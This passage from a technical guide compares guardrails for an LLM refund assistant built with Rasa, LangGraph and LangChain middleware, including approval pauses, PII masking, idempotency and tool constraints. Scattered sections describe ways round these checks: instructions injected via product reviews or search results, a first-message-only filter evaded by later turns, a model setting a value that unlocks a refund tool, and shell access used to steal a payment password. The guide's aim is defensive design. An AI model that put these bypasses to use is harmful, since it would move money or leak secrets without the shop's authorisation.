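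The release also added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that LLM applications use to call tools run by separate servers. A flow can call MCP tools without an agent. The developer names the tool in a step and specifies which slot supplies each argument, so a rule determines when the call happens and what it contains. With an agent, the LLM chooses among the tools and writes the arguments.

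The shop could use an agent for customers who don't know their order number. The start of the refund flow would change to this:

```yaml
steps:
  - call: order_finder
    exit_if:
      - slots.order_number is not null
  - collect: amount
  - action: check_owner
```

The agent might search for blenders, ask when the customer bought theirs, and search again. Rasa gives the agent a tool to fill each slot in the exit condition, here `set_slot_order_number`. Rasa checks the exit condition each time the agent uses such a tool. Once the condition is true, the flow continues with the amount, the ownership check and the branch at $200.

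| The developer fixes | The model decides |
|---|---|
| When the agent starts | Which tools to call, and in what order |
| Which tools it can reach | The arguments of each call |
| Which slots need a value before the flow continues | What those values are |
| Every step after the agent finishes | What the customer reads in the meantime |

The exit condition checks only that the agent has stored an order number, so it is still true if the agent picks the toaster order instead of the blender order. `check_owner` would also accept the toaster order, since the same customer placed it.

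Rasa also has a more open-ended kind of agent with no exit condition. The model ends the step by calling the `task_completed` tool. Neither kind has a time limit unless the developer sets one.

The list of tools matters most for the shop. If `order_finder` can reach `issue_refund`, the agent can pay $340 before the flow gets to the branch, so the branch can't prevent the payment. A developer can list either the tools an agent may use or the tools it may not. Listing the allowed tools is safer because the agent can't use a tool added to the server later until the developer lists it. For the refund flow, the list should contain `search_orders` and no tools that move money.

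Even `search_orders` needs an account number to find a customer's orders. If the model supplies that number, a customer can get it to use someone else's. Rasa lets custom tools receive login details in separate metadata that the model doesn't fill in, and the shop's tool should take the account number from there.

An agent's messages are also generated, even with the rephraser turned off. By default, the agent sends a short message before it runs its tools so that phone callers don't wait in silence. That message could announce a result that the tool then fails to deliver. If a customer asks the agent about suing, the model may also write its own answer instead of giving the prepared sentence. Customers can leave an agent for another flow and come back, but only if the LLM recognises the question as a digression.

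Rasa's change log for the summer of 2026 shows some of the problems that arose in practice. In certain flows, when a customer digressed while an agent was waiting for a reply, the agent received the digression as its next input. Version 3.18.2 fixed this on August 12. The next day's release fixed an internal error that had been ending conversations when a model misspelled a tool's name. Rasa now corrects the name if the match is clear and otherwise has the model try again. The documentation still labels these agents as beta.

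### Mantle and the releases of 2026

According to Goerz, Rasa's January release, 3.15, added tracing of every LLM call, so a developer can look up which commands the model wrote in a conversation that went wrong. The April release added tools that help AI coding assistants write, check and train Rasa projects. Goerz concedes that these assistants are good at Python but "not always good at Rasa", which agrees with Kharitonova and colleagues' findings on LLM-written projects for the older design.

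The larger change is Mantle, a new engine that Rasa released in beta with version 3.21.0 on October 20, 2026. That was the newest version in the change log at the end of October. Rasa's *Platform Overview* now presents Mantle as the core of its product, and the AI assistant in Rasa's Studio uses it to build new projects. Rasa continues to offer CALM alongside Mantle and fixed bugs in CALM in the same release.

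In Mantle, unlike in CALM, a developer starts by describing a task in plain language, in a file called a skill, and the LLM follows the description. Flows are optional. A skill is much quicker to write than a flow, but it puts the shop's rules back in a prompt, and the model may not follow them.

Rasa's *Skills*, which uses the engine's earlier name, Maestro, explains how to add firmer controls where mistakes are expensive. A prerequisite keeps a whole skill unavailable until, for example, the customer has logged in. An ordered block is a fixed sequence of steps, close to a CALM flow. A tool constraint hides a tool from the LLM until a condition holds:

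```yaml
tool_constraints:
  - issue_refund:
      requires: "session.project.refund_allowed"
```

Rasa's *Tools* adds that Mantle checks the condition again before it runs the function. Rasa says of these controls that "a jailbreak can't change that", meaning that no message can make the model call a tool it hasn't received. This is correct, but the condition depends on a stored value, and the LLM can write some stored values. If `refund_allowed` is one of them, the model can give itself access to the tool, so only the shop's code should be able to set that value.

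The constraint also doesn't check the arguments. If the shop's code approves a refund of $150 and sets `refund_allowed`, the LLM can still call `issue_refund` with an amount of 340 because the condition is true. The function should read the approved amount from storage and ignore any amount the LLM supplies.

Mantle can also roll back a bad value. If the developer writes a function named `run_after_setting_order_number`, Mantle runs it whenever the LLM records or corrects the order number. The function can look up the order's owner and return an error, in which case Mantle restores the previous value and gives the LLM the reason.

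On phone calls, a refund can also be issued twice. If the caller interrupts while `issue_refund` is waiting for the payment system, Mantle cancels the function but keeps the step pending, so the function can run again on the next turn. The first payment may already have gone through. Rasa advises checking for a cancelled turn immediately before any irreversible action, but that check can't catch an interruption that comes just after it. The payment system therefore has to detect the second request for order 58213 and reject it.

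Teams that tried Mantle early have also had to change their code, because Rasa renamed the engine's Python package from `rasa.calm_v2` to `rasa.mantle` during development of version 3.20 without keeping the old name as an alias. Tools that import from the old name fail to load after the upgrade. For a refund assistant that has to work in December 2026, a CALM flow without autonomous steps is the more settled choice, and its $200 branch is easier to inspect than a page of instructions with constraints.

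## LangGraph and explicit control flow, from 2024

LangGraph is a library for writing an application as a graph, a set of steps and the possible moves between them. Like a Rasa flow, a graph can send refund requests above $200 to a person. But the developer writes each step as an ordinary function, and LangGraph has no ready-made handling for corrections and digressions.

### Chains and agents, 2022 and 2023

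LangGraph's predecessor, LangChain, began in autumn 2022 as a side project of perhaps 800 lines of Python, as its founder Chase recalls in *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain* (2025). Developers could combine model calls in a chain, where code fixed the order of the steps, or in an agent, where the model chose the steps and a component named `AgentExecutor` ran the loop.

Neither chains nor agents suited refunds. A chain could look up an order before paying every time, but it couldn't loop back when a customer mistyped the order number. An agent could search again, but it could also pay before looking up the order. LangChain acknowledged in *LangGraph* (2024), the post that introduced the library, that the agent loop left nearly every decision to the model. Developers with agents in production wanted to make a particular tool run first, control how tools ran, and use different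 prompts at different stages of a task.

Chase dates the complaints to the summer of 2023. Some were about bugs and poor documentation, which the company could fix. Others were about the lack of control, which was harder to fix because the simple interfaces that helped people start got in their way later. Chase writes in *LangChain's Second Birthday* (2024) that the ready-made chains were too rigid and the ready-made agents too unreliable.

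The company also considered building on existing workflow software, but decided against it for reasons given in *Building LangGraph* (Campos, 2025). Tools like Apache Airflow can't loop. Engines such as Temporal can save and resume long programs, but they couldn't stream a model's reply, and they added a delay between steps that chat users would have noticed.

LangGraph came out in January 2024. LangChain then phased out `AgentExecutor`, and its own agents have run on LangGraph since version 1.0, released in October 2025. As of late November 2026, the newest release was 1.2.24.

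### State, nodes and edges

The state is the set of named values that the steps share. For the shop's refunds, it might look like this:

```python
class Refund(TypedDict):
    message: str
    account: str
    order: str
    amount: float
    is_owner: bool
    approved: bool
    history: Annotated[list[str], operator.add]
```

A node is a function that reads the state and returns the values it changes. By default, a new value replaces the old one. But the last line of the state attaches a reducer to `history`, a function that combines the old value with the new. Here the reducer joins two lists, so if `history` is `["order found"]` and a node returns `["refund paid"]` for it, the result is `["order found", "refund paid"]`.

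Reducers can cause a subtle mistake in guardrail code. Suppose the shop collects validation errors in a list whose reducer appends new items. If a node returns an empty list after a successful retry, the old errors remain. LangChain provides a separate `Overwrite` instruction for clearing such a value.

The shop's graph has five nodes. Leaving out `refuse`, which only records that the shop declined the refund, the functions are:

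```python
def read_message(state):
    return {"order": find_order_number(state["message"])}

def check_order(state):
    record = orders.get(state["order"])
    return {
        "amount": record.price,
        "is_owner": record.account == state["account"],
    }

def choose(state):
    if not state["is_owner"]:
        return "refuse"
    return "approval" if state["amount"] > 200 else "pay"

def approval(state):
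    answer = interrupt(
        {"order": state["order"], "amount": state["amount"]}
    )
    return {"approved": answer is True}

def after_approval(state):
    return "pay" if state["approved"] else "refuse"

def pay(state):
    payments.refund(
        state["order"], state["amount"], key="refund-" + state["order"]
    )
    return {"history": ["refund paid"]}
```

Only `find_order_number` uses an LLM. `orders` and `payments` stand for the shop's database and its payment service, and the program fills in `account` from the customer's login.

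`choose` and `after_approval` aren't nodes. They are routing functions, which read the state and return the name of the next node. The developer connects everything with edges:

```python
builder = StateGraph(Refund)
for node in (read_message, check_order, approval, pay, refuse):
    builder.add_node(node)

builder.add_edge(START, "read_message")
builder.add_edge("read_message", "check_order")
builder.add_conditional_edges("check_order", choose)
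builder.add_conditional_edges("approval", after_approval)
builder.add_edge("pay", END)
builder.add_edge("refuse", END)

graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=checkpointer)
```

A fixed edge always leads to the same node, so `check_order` always follows `read_message`. A conditional edge calls a routing function. The last line checks the structure for problems, such as nodes that nothing connects to, and produces a graph the program can run.

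### Execution in rounds

LangGraph runs a graph in rounds called super-steps, a method taken from Pregel, Google's system for processing large graphs. At the start of a round, LangGraph picks every node with new input and gives each one its own copy of the state. The nodes run in parallel. When all have finished, LangGraph merges their updates in a fixed order, regardless of which finished first, and starts the next round. The run ends when no node has anything left to do.

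A routing function can return a list of nodes to run in parallel, which helps with the two requests in the blender message. If `read_message` also recorded that the customer had asked about suing, the graph could check the order and queue the prepared sentence about lawyers in the same round. An LLM would still have to detect the legal question first.

LangGraph also limits the number of rounds in a run and stops with an error when a run reaches the limit. The default has been 10,007 since version 1.1.4. The refund graph never needs more than a few rounds, but in an agent loop that alternates between a model node and a tool node, 10,007 rounds is about 5,000 model calls, so the default does little to stop a runaway agent. A developer can set a lower limit, such as 30, with `recursion_limit`. Reaching the limit doesn't undo anything the nodes have already done.

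### Checkpoints, and the pause for approval

After each round, a component called a checkpointer saves the state and the name of the next node as a checkpoint. Each checkpoint belongs to a thread, usually one conversation, and the program supplies the thread's ID each time it runs the graph.

Suppose the customer with the broken blender gives the order number in the first message. The run goes as follows:

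| When | Node | Change to the state | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | `read_message` | `order` becomes 58213 | `check_order` |
| Friday | `check_order` | `amount` becomes 340 and `is_owner` becomes true | `approval`, because 340 is above 200 |
| Friday | `approval` | None | The run pauses |
| Monday | `approval`, again | `approved` becomes true | `pay` |
| Monday | `pay` | `history` gains "refund paid" | The run ends |

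`interrupt` pauses the graph and passes the order number and the amount to the surrounding program. The program can show them to an employee and shut down over the weekend, because the checkpoint contains everything LangGraph needs to continue. On Monday the program runs the graph again with the same thread ID and `Command(resume=True)`, and `True` becomes the value of `answer`. One reason Campos gives for splitting a program into discrete steps is that a single long loop held in memory can't be saved on one machine and resumed on another.

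The shop has to choose where and when to save. With `InMemorySaver`, common in tutorials, it would lose every checkpoint when the program restarts, including Friday's pending approvals. A database such as Postgres avoids this. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph's `exit` mode saves only when the run stops or pauses, while `sync` mode finishes saving each checkpoint before the next round begins. `sync` is slower but sensible for payments.

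By default, each checkpoint contains every value in the state, including the customer's message. If the program doesn't mask the card number before starting the graph, the checkpoint database will hold several copies of it.

### Who answered, and what they answered

LangGraph passes on whatever resume value it receives without verifying that an employee sent it, so the shop's program has to check the sender's permissions and keep customers from reaching the code that resumes a run.

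The form of the answer matters too. An example in LangChain's *Interrupts* tests the answer with `if is_approved`. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so if an approval page sent the word "no", this check would approve the refund. The shop's `approval` node accepts only the value `True`. Since version 1.2.12, a developer can instead attach a schema to the interrupt, and LangGraph validates the answer if the schema is a Python type, but not if it is a plain JSON Schema dictionary.

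An interrupt can also fail to pause the graph. LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, so if the developer has wrapped the call in code that catches every exception, that code also catches the pause and the node continues without an answer. Any payment later in the same node would then go ahead without approval.

If the company already has an approval system, LangChain recommends treating the resume value only as a signal that someone has returned. One node submits the request and saves its ID, and a second node pauses. When the graph resumes, it gets the decision from the approval system. Version 1.2.20, from November 5, 2026, added a strict mode that rejects stale answers, according to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes*. This could help when an employee clicks "approve" on a page that has been open since an earlier question.

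A resumed run uses its saved state with the current version of the graph. If the shop adds a fraud check before `approval` on Sunday, a refund that has been paused at `approval` since Friday will skip the check, because the run restarts at that node. If the shop renames `approval` while refunds are waiting there, those runs fail because LangGraph can't find the node, which is in one sense safer than skipping a check.

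### Why a payment can happen twice

When a run resumes, LangGraph doesn't continue from the line with the interrupt. It runs the whole node again from the top, and this time `interrupt` returns the answer instead of pausing. In the shop's `approval` node this is harmless because nothing comes before the interrupt. This node is different:

```python
def pay_and_ask_about_return(state):
    payments.refund(state["order"], state["amount"])
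    must_return = interrupt("Should the customer send it back?")
    return {"must_return": must_return}
```

A refund of $150 needs no approval, so the developer's code pays it at once and then pauses to ask an employee about the return. The customer receives $150 before the pause and another $150 when the node reruns after it. With three interrupts in the node, the payment would run four times. The bug is easy to miss because a test that stops at the pause shows only one payment.

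The simplest remedy is to put the interrupt first. A cleaner one is to give the payment its own node, as in the refund graph, so that resuming `approval` doesn't rerun `pay`. A developer in the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* objects to the extra node, calling it "ceremony forced by the runtime". The developer found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but it also turns on during ordinary retries, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to pay.

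Even correctly ordered code can send a refund twice. Suppose `pay` sends the refund, the payment service accepts it, and the program crashes before LangGraph saves the next checkpoint. The last checkpoint lists `pay` as the next node, so LangGraph runs it again. A retry policy can also repeat `pay` after a network error. The time limits for nodes that LangChain's *Changelog* lists under version 1.2.0 can cause the same problem. When a node takes too long, LangGraph discards its changes to the state and may retry it, but the payment service may already have sent the money. LangChain states that retries don't guarantee that outside effects happen exactly once.

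The payment service has to recognise the repeated request, which it can do if the program attaches an idempotency key to each payment request and reuses that key when it retries. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result without paying again. Slides from UT Austin give the payment company Stripe's `Idempotency-Key` header as an example.

In the shop's graph the key is `refund-58213`, which is the same on every attempt. If a developer generated a random key inside `pay`, each attempt would get a new key and the protection would be lost. AWS lists this as a common mistake. However, the shop's key allows only one refund per order. If the shop wants to refund two blenders from the same order separately, an earlier node should create a number for each refund and store it in the state. In `sync` mode, LangGraph saves that number before `pay` starts.

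For a payment service without such keys, the documentation for AWS's workflow software suggests running the step at most once, with retries turned off. The shop then risks a missing refund instead of a double one, and an employee has to check the payment records after a crash. It is worth checking those records before issuing any refund, since someone may have already refunded the blender by phone over the weekend.

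Developers can trigger the same problem while debugging, because replaying a LangGraph thread from an old checkpoint calls outside services again. Someone investigating last week's $150 refund could pay it a second time if `pay` had no key.

### What the edges guarantee

In the refund graph, only two routes lead to `pay`. One starts at `check_order` when the customer owns the order and the amount is at most $200. The other starts at `approval` after an employee answers `True`. An instruction hidden in a product review can't open a third route, because neither routing function reads reviews. A colleague can check this in a few minutes by reading the edges.

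The guarantee holds only if the graph's edges are correct. If someone adds a fixed edge from `check_order` to `pay` and leaves the conditional edge in place, LangGraph follows both. For the $340 refund, `approval` and `pay` would run in the same round, and the refund would be paid before the employee had approved it. LangChain therefore advises using either fixed or conditional edges from a node, but not both.

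A routing function may also call an LLM. The edges then limit which nodes the model can choose, but its choice among them is statistical. If the shop's graph used a model to decide whether a refund needs approval, its diagram would look much the same, but it would sometimes send a $340 refund straight to `pay` without approval.

The edges also don't control what happens inside a node. If a later node has an LLM write the reply to the customer, that reply can repeat a card number or predict the outcome of a lawsuit even when the run follows every edge correctly. The shop could add a node that runs its Guardrails AI validators on the draft, and a conditional edge that returns to the writing node if the draft fails. LangGraph guarantees that the validation node runs before the reply goes out, but catching unacceptable text still depends on the validators.

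### Where the amount comes from

`choose` always compares `amount` with 200 correctly, but whether this enforces the shop's rule depends on how `amount` was set.

In the graph above, the refund amount comes from the order database. If the developer instead had an LLM extract it from the customer's message, a customer who bought a $20 kettle could write "please refund my $190", and the graph would pay $190 without approval, because 190 is below the limit. Using two sources is a worse mistake. If `choose` uses the model's figure and `pay` uses the database price, a model that misreads $340 as $34 sends the run down the branch for small refunds, which then pays $340. The routing function and the payment should read the same value from the state, and no node in between should be able to change it.

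LangGraph doesn't enforce that last condition, since any node can write to any value in the state. A node that copies all of a model's structured output into the state could overwrite `amount`, or even set `approved` to true. A safer node copies only the fields it needs, as `read_message` does with `order`.

Even the figure from the database depends on a model here, because an LLM extracts the order number. If the LLM picks the wrong order but it belongs to the same customer, the ownership check would still pass, as in the Rasa flow, so the customer should confirm the item before the payment.

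Each new thread starts with an empty state, so `check_order` also has to add up earlier refunds from the shop's payment records to catch two refunds of $170.

### A fixed graph and a free agent loop

A graph can also contain the kind of agent that `AgentExecutor` used to run. One of LangChain's examples has two nodes, `agent` and `tool_node`. The `agent` node calls the model. If the response contains tool calls, a conditional edge leads to `tool_node`; otherwise, it leads to the end. A fixed edge leads from `tool_node` back to `agent`.

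This is a valid LangGraph program, but its edges guarantee almost nothing about refunds. They ensure that tools run only after the model requests them, but the model's output still determines which tools run, in what order and with what arguments. If `issue_refund` is among the tools, the model can issue a $340 refund on the first pass. Knowing that an assistant uses LangGraph therefore tells us little about its safety unless we also know which decisions the edges fix.

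LangChain's example puts the approval inside the tool, which calls `interrupt` before acting. This covers every use of that tool, but it can again cause repeated payments. A model can request several tool calls in one response, and `tool_node` runs them one after another. If the model requests refunds of $150 and $340, and the tool pauses only for amounts above $200, the first refund goes out and the second pauses. After the employee answers, `tool_node` restarts from the beginning and pays the $150 a second time unless the tool uses an idempotency key.

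The shop can instead keep the payment outside the agent's loop, as in the Rasa flow whose agent only looks up the order. When the model's response includes a refund call, the routing function sends the run to `check_order` instead of `tool_node`, and the run continues through the fixed part of the graph. The routing function has to inspect every call in the response, since a refund call may come after a search.

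Many developers now start from LangChain's ready-made agent loop, which also offers human approval as middleware, and never define a graph themselves. Campos concedes that developers may not need LangGraph or any other framework for an agent with one prompt and no tools. The refund assistant has more need of one, because a refund may wait a weekend for approval and must not be paid twice.

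## LangChain middleware and checks inside the agent loop, from 2025

LangChain's `create_agent` function builds an agent loop from a model and a list of tools. According to LangChain's *Agents*, the loop ends when the model produces a final output or the program reaches an iteration limit. Until then, the model chooses which tools run and in what order, so the shop needs checks that apply whatever the model chooses.

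LangChain introduced middleware with the alpha version of LangChain 1.0. Middleware is code that the framework runs at set moments in the agent loop, so developers can use it for guardrail checks.

### Six places to run code

A hook is a moment at which middleware can run. LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists six:

| Hook | When it runs | What it can do | Possible use in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
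| `before_agent` | Once per run, before the loop | Change the state or end the run | Turn away someone who has sent 100 messages in an hour |
| `before_model` | Before each model call | Change the messages or end the run | Mask card numbers |
| `wrap_model_call` | Around each model call | Change the prompt, model or tools; skip or repeat the call | Hide `issue_refund` until the customer logs in |
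| `after_model` | After each model response, before any tool runs | Change the response, end the run or return to the model | Pause for approval |
| `wrap_tool_call` | Around each tool call | Change, skip or repeat the call | Check who owns the order |
| `after_agent` | Once per run, after the loop | Replace the final reply | Check for legal advice |

A run usually covers one customer message and everything the agent does in response. If a hook ends the run early, the `after_agent` hooks still run, so a check on the final reply there also covers replies from other middleware.

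Unlike the other hooks, the two `wrap` hooks each receive the request and a function, usually named `handler`, that carries it out. Calling `handler` once runs the tool normally, and calling it again repeats the tool. If the middleware never calls `handler`, the tool doesn't run, so a fixed rule here can stop a refund.

Hiding `issue_refund` with `wrap_model_call` makes the model less likely to request it, but this is a weaker safeguard because the developer still has to register every tool with the agent at the start. The shop should therefore also check the call itself.

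### The order of several middleware

If a developer lists middleware A, B and C, their `before` hooks run in that order and their `after` hooks run in reverse. The `wrap` hooks are nested, with A's outermost and C's directly around the model or tool.

The first middleware in the list handles the customer's message first and the model's response last. Suppose A masks card numbers and B, listed after it, logs messages. B logs the customer's message after A has masked it, but B's `after_model` hook runs before A's, so B logs any card number in the model's response unmasked. Writing the log in `after_agent` avoids this, because every `after_model` hook has finished by then.

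All `before_agent` hooks run before any `before_model` hook. LangChain's personal-data middleware uses `before_model`, so a moderation check in `before_agent` that sends the message to an outside service will send any card number in it unmasked, even if the developer listed the masking middleware first.

An example in LangChain's *Guardrails* uses `before_agent` to reject requests that contain banned words, but it reads only the first message in the state. If the program saves conversations, that message stays the same on every later turn, so a customer could open with "hello" and then use banned words without being blocked by the filter. A developer who copies this example should change it to check the latest message.

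### Masking personal data

LangChain's `PIIMiddleware` looks for personally identifiable information. It has built-in detectors for email addresses, card numbers, web addresses, and two kinds of network address. For anything else, such as a customer number, the developer supplies a text pattern or a function. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware* describes four strategies for what it finds:

| Strategy | What replaces 4111 1111 1111 1111 |
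|---|---|
| `redact` (default) | `[REDACTED_CREDIT_CARD]` |
| `mask` | `****-****-****-1111` |
| `hash` | A code that is always the same for the same number |
| `block` | Nothing; the middleware raises an error |

`mask` suits the shop because the assistant can still tell the customer which card will receive the money. `block` would reject the whole message about the broken blender, including a legitimate refund request.

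The `hash` option lets an analyst see that two conversations involved the same card without seeing its number, but it is less secure than it looks. If someone knows the first six and last four digits, the remaining six have a million possible combinations, of which only 100,000 pass the Luhn test. A computer can hash all of those almost instantly and compare the results. Hashing with a secret key would prevent this, but the middleware has no setting for one.

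By default, `PIIMiddleware` checks what the user writes but not the model's output or the results of tools. If the order record contains the full card number, it reaches the model when the agent looks up the order, and the model can repeat it to the customer. To enforce its rule, the shop has to turn on both `apply_to_tool_results` and `apply_to_output`.

The original number may also remain elsewhere. LangChain warns users of a related JavaScript middleware that personal data can remain in checkpoints, logs and tool call arguments. The Python version can't mask anything until the run starts, so a web server that logs incoming messages will already have the number. The safest place to mask it is in the shop's own code, before it calls the agent.

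### A card number split across a stream

`PIIMiddleware` can also catch a card number split across two pieces of a streamed reply, such as "Your $340 will go back to card 4111 1111" followed by " 1111 1111 within five days."

Since version 1.3.2, turning on `apply_to_output` also adds a filter to the stream. The filter holds back the last 128 characters of each block of text until more text arrives or the block ends. For this reply, it works as follows:

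1. The first piece is 40 characters long, so the filter holds all of it and sends nothing.
2. The second piece arrives. The filter runs the card detector on the held text and the new piece together, and finds the 16 digits.
3. The block ends, and the filter sends "Your $340 will go back to card \*\*\*\*-\*\*\*\*-\*\*\*\*-1111 within five days."

The customer sees the text with a lag of 128 characters, or about two lines, so a reply shorter than that appears all at once.

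TYPO3's *ADR-088*, a design record from a web publishing project, describes a similar filter that holds back 128 bytes. It explains that the filter must search the original text each time, not text it has already altered. If the filter replaced the first half of a secret key that starts with `sk-` with `sk-***`, the second half would get through, because `sk-***` followed by more letters no longer matches the pattern for a key.

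The method fails for secrets longer than 128 characters, because the filter can send the start of one before the rest arrives. Some access tokens are that long, though card numbers are much shorter.

The filter also changes only the streamed output. A separate step masks the copy in the agent's state after each model response. LangChain promises the stream filter only for its newer event-streaming interface, so a developer who streams replies another way should test whether the filter masks a card number.

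### Pausing for a person

`HumanInTheLoopMiddleware` pauses the agent before chosen tool calls. The developer lists the tools that need approval and can add a `when` condition so that only some calls pause. Tools that aren't listed are approved automatically, according to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware* documentation. If a colleague later adds a tool called `issue_store_credit` and forgets to list it, the agent can issue $1,000 of credit without anyone's approval.

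The reviewer has up to four options, which LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes:

- `approve` runs the call as the model wrote it.
- `edit` runs it with different arguments.
- `reject` skips the call and sends the model the reason.
- `respond` skips the call and gives the model the reviewer's message as the tool's result.

`respond` is for tools used to ask a person something. It is the wrong way to refuse a refund, because the model receives the message as a successful result and may tell the customer that the money is coming.

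Editing is risky for payments too. Suppose the reviewer changes $340 to $170 because only one of two blenders broke. The model may then make a second call for the remaining $170, which is below the limit and needs no approval. By default, LangChain adds a note that the change was intentional and the original call should not be repeated, but the model may not follow it. The developer can prevent edits by restricting reviewers to `approve` and `reject`.

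The pause is a LangGraph interrupt, so the agent needs a thread ID and a checkpointer, preferably one that uses a database.

LangChain runs the `when` condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition is now false, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even if it was `reject`. Suppose the $340 refund pauses on Friday, and on Saturday the shop raises its limit to $500. On Monday an employee rejects the refund because a colleague has already paid it by phone. The condition is now false because 340 is below 500, so the agent pays the refund anyway. The condition should depend only on the call's arguments and a limit that doesn't change while the refund is waiting.

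### The refund request with both middleware

The ownership rule needs a custom check. In this code, `orders` is the shop's database, and the program sets `account` from the customer's login each time it runs the agent:

```python
@wrap_tool_call
def verified_customer(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] == "issue_refund":
        account = request.runtime.context.account
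        record = orders.get(call["args"]["order"])
        if not account or not record or record.account != account:
            return ToolMessage(
                "Refused: the order isn't on this customer's account.",
                tool_call_id=call["id"],
                status="error",
            )
    return handler(request)
```

The model writes the order number but cannot set `account`. The test for an empty `account` matters because an order placed without logging in may also have no account, and the two empty values would match.

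The agent combines this check with the two ready-made middleware:

```python
def above_limit(request):
    return request.tool_call["args"]["amount"] > 200

agent = create_agent(
    model="gpt-6.1-sol",
    tools=[find_order, issue_refund],
    context_schema=Login,
    middleware=[
        PIIMiddleware(
            "credit_card",
            strategy="mask",
            apply_to_output=True,
            apply_to_tool_results=True,
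        ),
        HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
            interrupt_on={
                "issue_refund": {
                    "allowed_decisions": ["approve", "reject"],
                    "when": above_limit,
                }
            }
        ),
        verified_customer,
    ],
    checkpointer=checkpointer,
)
```

If the model leaves out the amount, `above_limit` raises an error and the refund doesn't go through. If `above_limit` treated a missing amount as 0, the refund would skip the approval.

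The request about the broken blender then goes as follows:

| When | What the model or employee does | What the middleware does |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | The customer's message is about to reach the model | Masks the card number |
| Friday | The model calls `find_order` | Lets the call run, then masks the card number in the order record |
| Friday | The model calls `issue_refund` for order 58213 and $340 | Pauses, because 340 is above 200 |
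| Monday | An employee approves | Confirms that the order is on the customer's account and lets the payment run |
| Monday | The model writes the reply | Checks it for card numbers |

The pause stops the whole run, so the customer gets no final reply until Monday. The shop's program has to detect the pause and send the customer a message that someone is reviewing the refund.

Nothing in this agent checks for legal advice, so the final reply could still predict the outcome of a lawsuit. An `after_agent` hook could run a topic validator and replace a bad reply with the prepared sentence about lawyers. LangChain's example of such a hook asks a small model to answer SAFE or UNSAFE and replaces the reply only if the answer contains "UNSAFE", so the original reply goes out if the model returns an empty answer. The shop should send the reply only when the answer is exactly "SAFE". It also has to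 turn off streaming for these replies, because otherwise customers see the text before `after_agent` runs.

### One pause per response, or one per call

In the default mode, the approval middleware pauses once for each model response and lists every call that needs a decision. None of the tools in that response runs until the reviewer answers. This avoids the double payment that can happen when a tool pauses itself after another refund has gone out. But the decisions have to be in the same order as the calls. If the approval page sends them in the wrong order, it could approve a $900 refund that the reviewer rejected and reject a $340 refund that the reviewer approved.

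The default pause also comes before `verified_customer` runs. If someone requests a refund on another person's order, an employee may spend time approving it before the ownership check blocks it.

Version 1.4.6 added a per-call mode, which LangChain recommends for new agents and plans to make the default. Each call has its own pause and ID, and calls that need no approval run immediately. LangGraph also checks that each answer has the right form before saving it. But if an employee's page sends several answers together and one is invalid, the other tools may run and still appear to be waiting. Answering them again would run them twice, so `issue_refund` still needs an idempotency key.

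In this mode, the review takes place inside the chain of `wrap_tool_call` hooks, so the sequence of middleware in the list matters. If `verified_customer` comes before the approval middleware, it blocks requests for another customer's order before an employee has to review them. But if the shop allows edits, an employee who mistypes the order number can send the refund to someone else's order, because the ownership check ran only on the original number. The shop can prevent this by allowing only `approve` and `reject`.

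### What the developer has to supply

LangChain supplies the hooks, the order they run in, the pause and a few checks. The developer has to write the shop's own rules, such as the $200 limit and which orders belong to which account, and choose the right hook for each.

LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* includes general-purpose limits on model calls and tool calls. The limits on model calls stop a runaway loop long before LangGraph's default limit does. The shop could use a tool-call limit to allow one `issue_refund` call per conversation, but it would still have to add up past payments because a customer could start a second conversation.

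Auto mode, a beta feature, is the closest thing to a ready-made rule for actions. Before each call to a listed tool, a second model estimates the probability that the call is risky or that the user didn't authorise it. Auto mode blocks the call if the probability is 0.5 or higher. This might catch an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a product review. It is a poor fit for the shop's approval rule because the user is the customer, and a customer who requests a $340 payment has already authorised it.

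The developer also decides what happens when a check fails. LangChain advises against letting errors in middleware crash the agent. That is sensible for a logger, but `verified_customer` shouldn't catch a database error and call `handler` anyway, because the shop could then refund an order without confirming who owns it.

LangChain's tool-retry middleware applies to every tool unless the developer names specific ones, and by default it attempts each call up to three times. If a developer adds it for an unreliable search tool without naming that tool, the agent will also retry failed payments.

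### Tools that run on the provider's servers

Some models have built-in tools, such as web search and code interpreters, that LangChain describes as running "server-side", on the model provider's computers. `wrap_tool_call` surrounds calls that the application is about to make, so it doesn't cover these tools, which the application never calls. TanStack's *Persistence (Advanced)*, documentation for another framework, describes the same arrangement, in which the provider runs the search, the result arrives as part of the model's response, and the agent loop never tries to run the tool.

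The approval middleware can't help either, because it inspects the model's response after the search has happened. Suppose the shop turns on web search so that its assistant can look up blender faults. The model could put the customer's name or order details in a search query, and no tool wrapper could remove them first. A web page in the results could also contain instructions to the model, which would reach it before the shop's code could inspect them.

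The refund is safe from this as long as `issue_refund` runs in the shop's own program. For searches, the shop can mask personal data before the model call, or replace the built-in search with its own tool that goes through `wrap_tool_call`. The second option takes more work but lets the shop check both the query and the results.

### Checks that share the agent's process

Middleware is Python code that runs in the same process as the agent. Any code in that process can read the same memory, files and passwords, so a malicious package like the Guardrails AI release of May 2026 could read the payment password and send refunds without calling `issue_refund`. NVD also lists serious security flaws in LangChain, such as CVE-2025-68664.

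LangChain's shell tool lets a model run commands on the computer, by default with full access to the machine. If the shop added this tool, an injected instruction could lead the model to find the payment password in a settings file and contact the payment service directly, even without a malicious package. `verified_customer` would let the command through because it checks only calls to `issue_refund`.

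The shell tool can redact secrets from a command's output, but LangChain warns that redaction happens only after the command has run, so it doesn't stop the command from sending the secrets elsewhere. The human-approval middleware doesn't currently work with the tool's persistent sessions.

A developer can run shell commands in a separate container, which keeps them away from the shop's files if the container holds no passwords. Leaving out the shell tool is simpler for the refund assistant. The shop can also move the payment password to a small separate service that checks the owner and the amount before it pays. The agent's process would then hold only a credential for requesting refunds, and code that bypassed the middleware would still have to pass the service's checks.

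## Measurements of accuracy, delay and rule-following, 2024 to 2026

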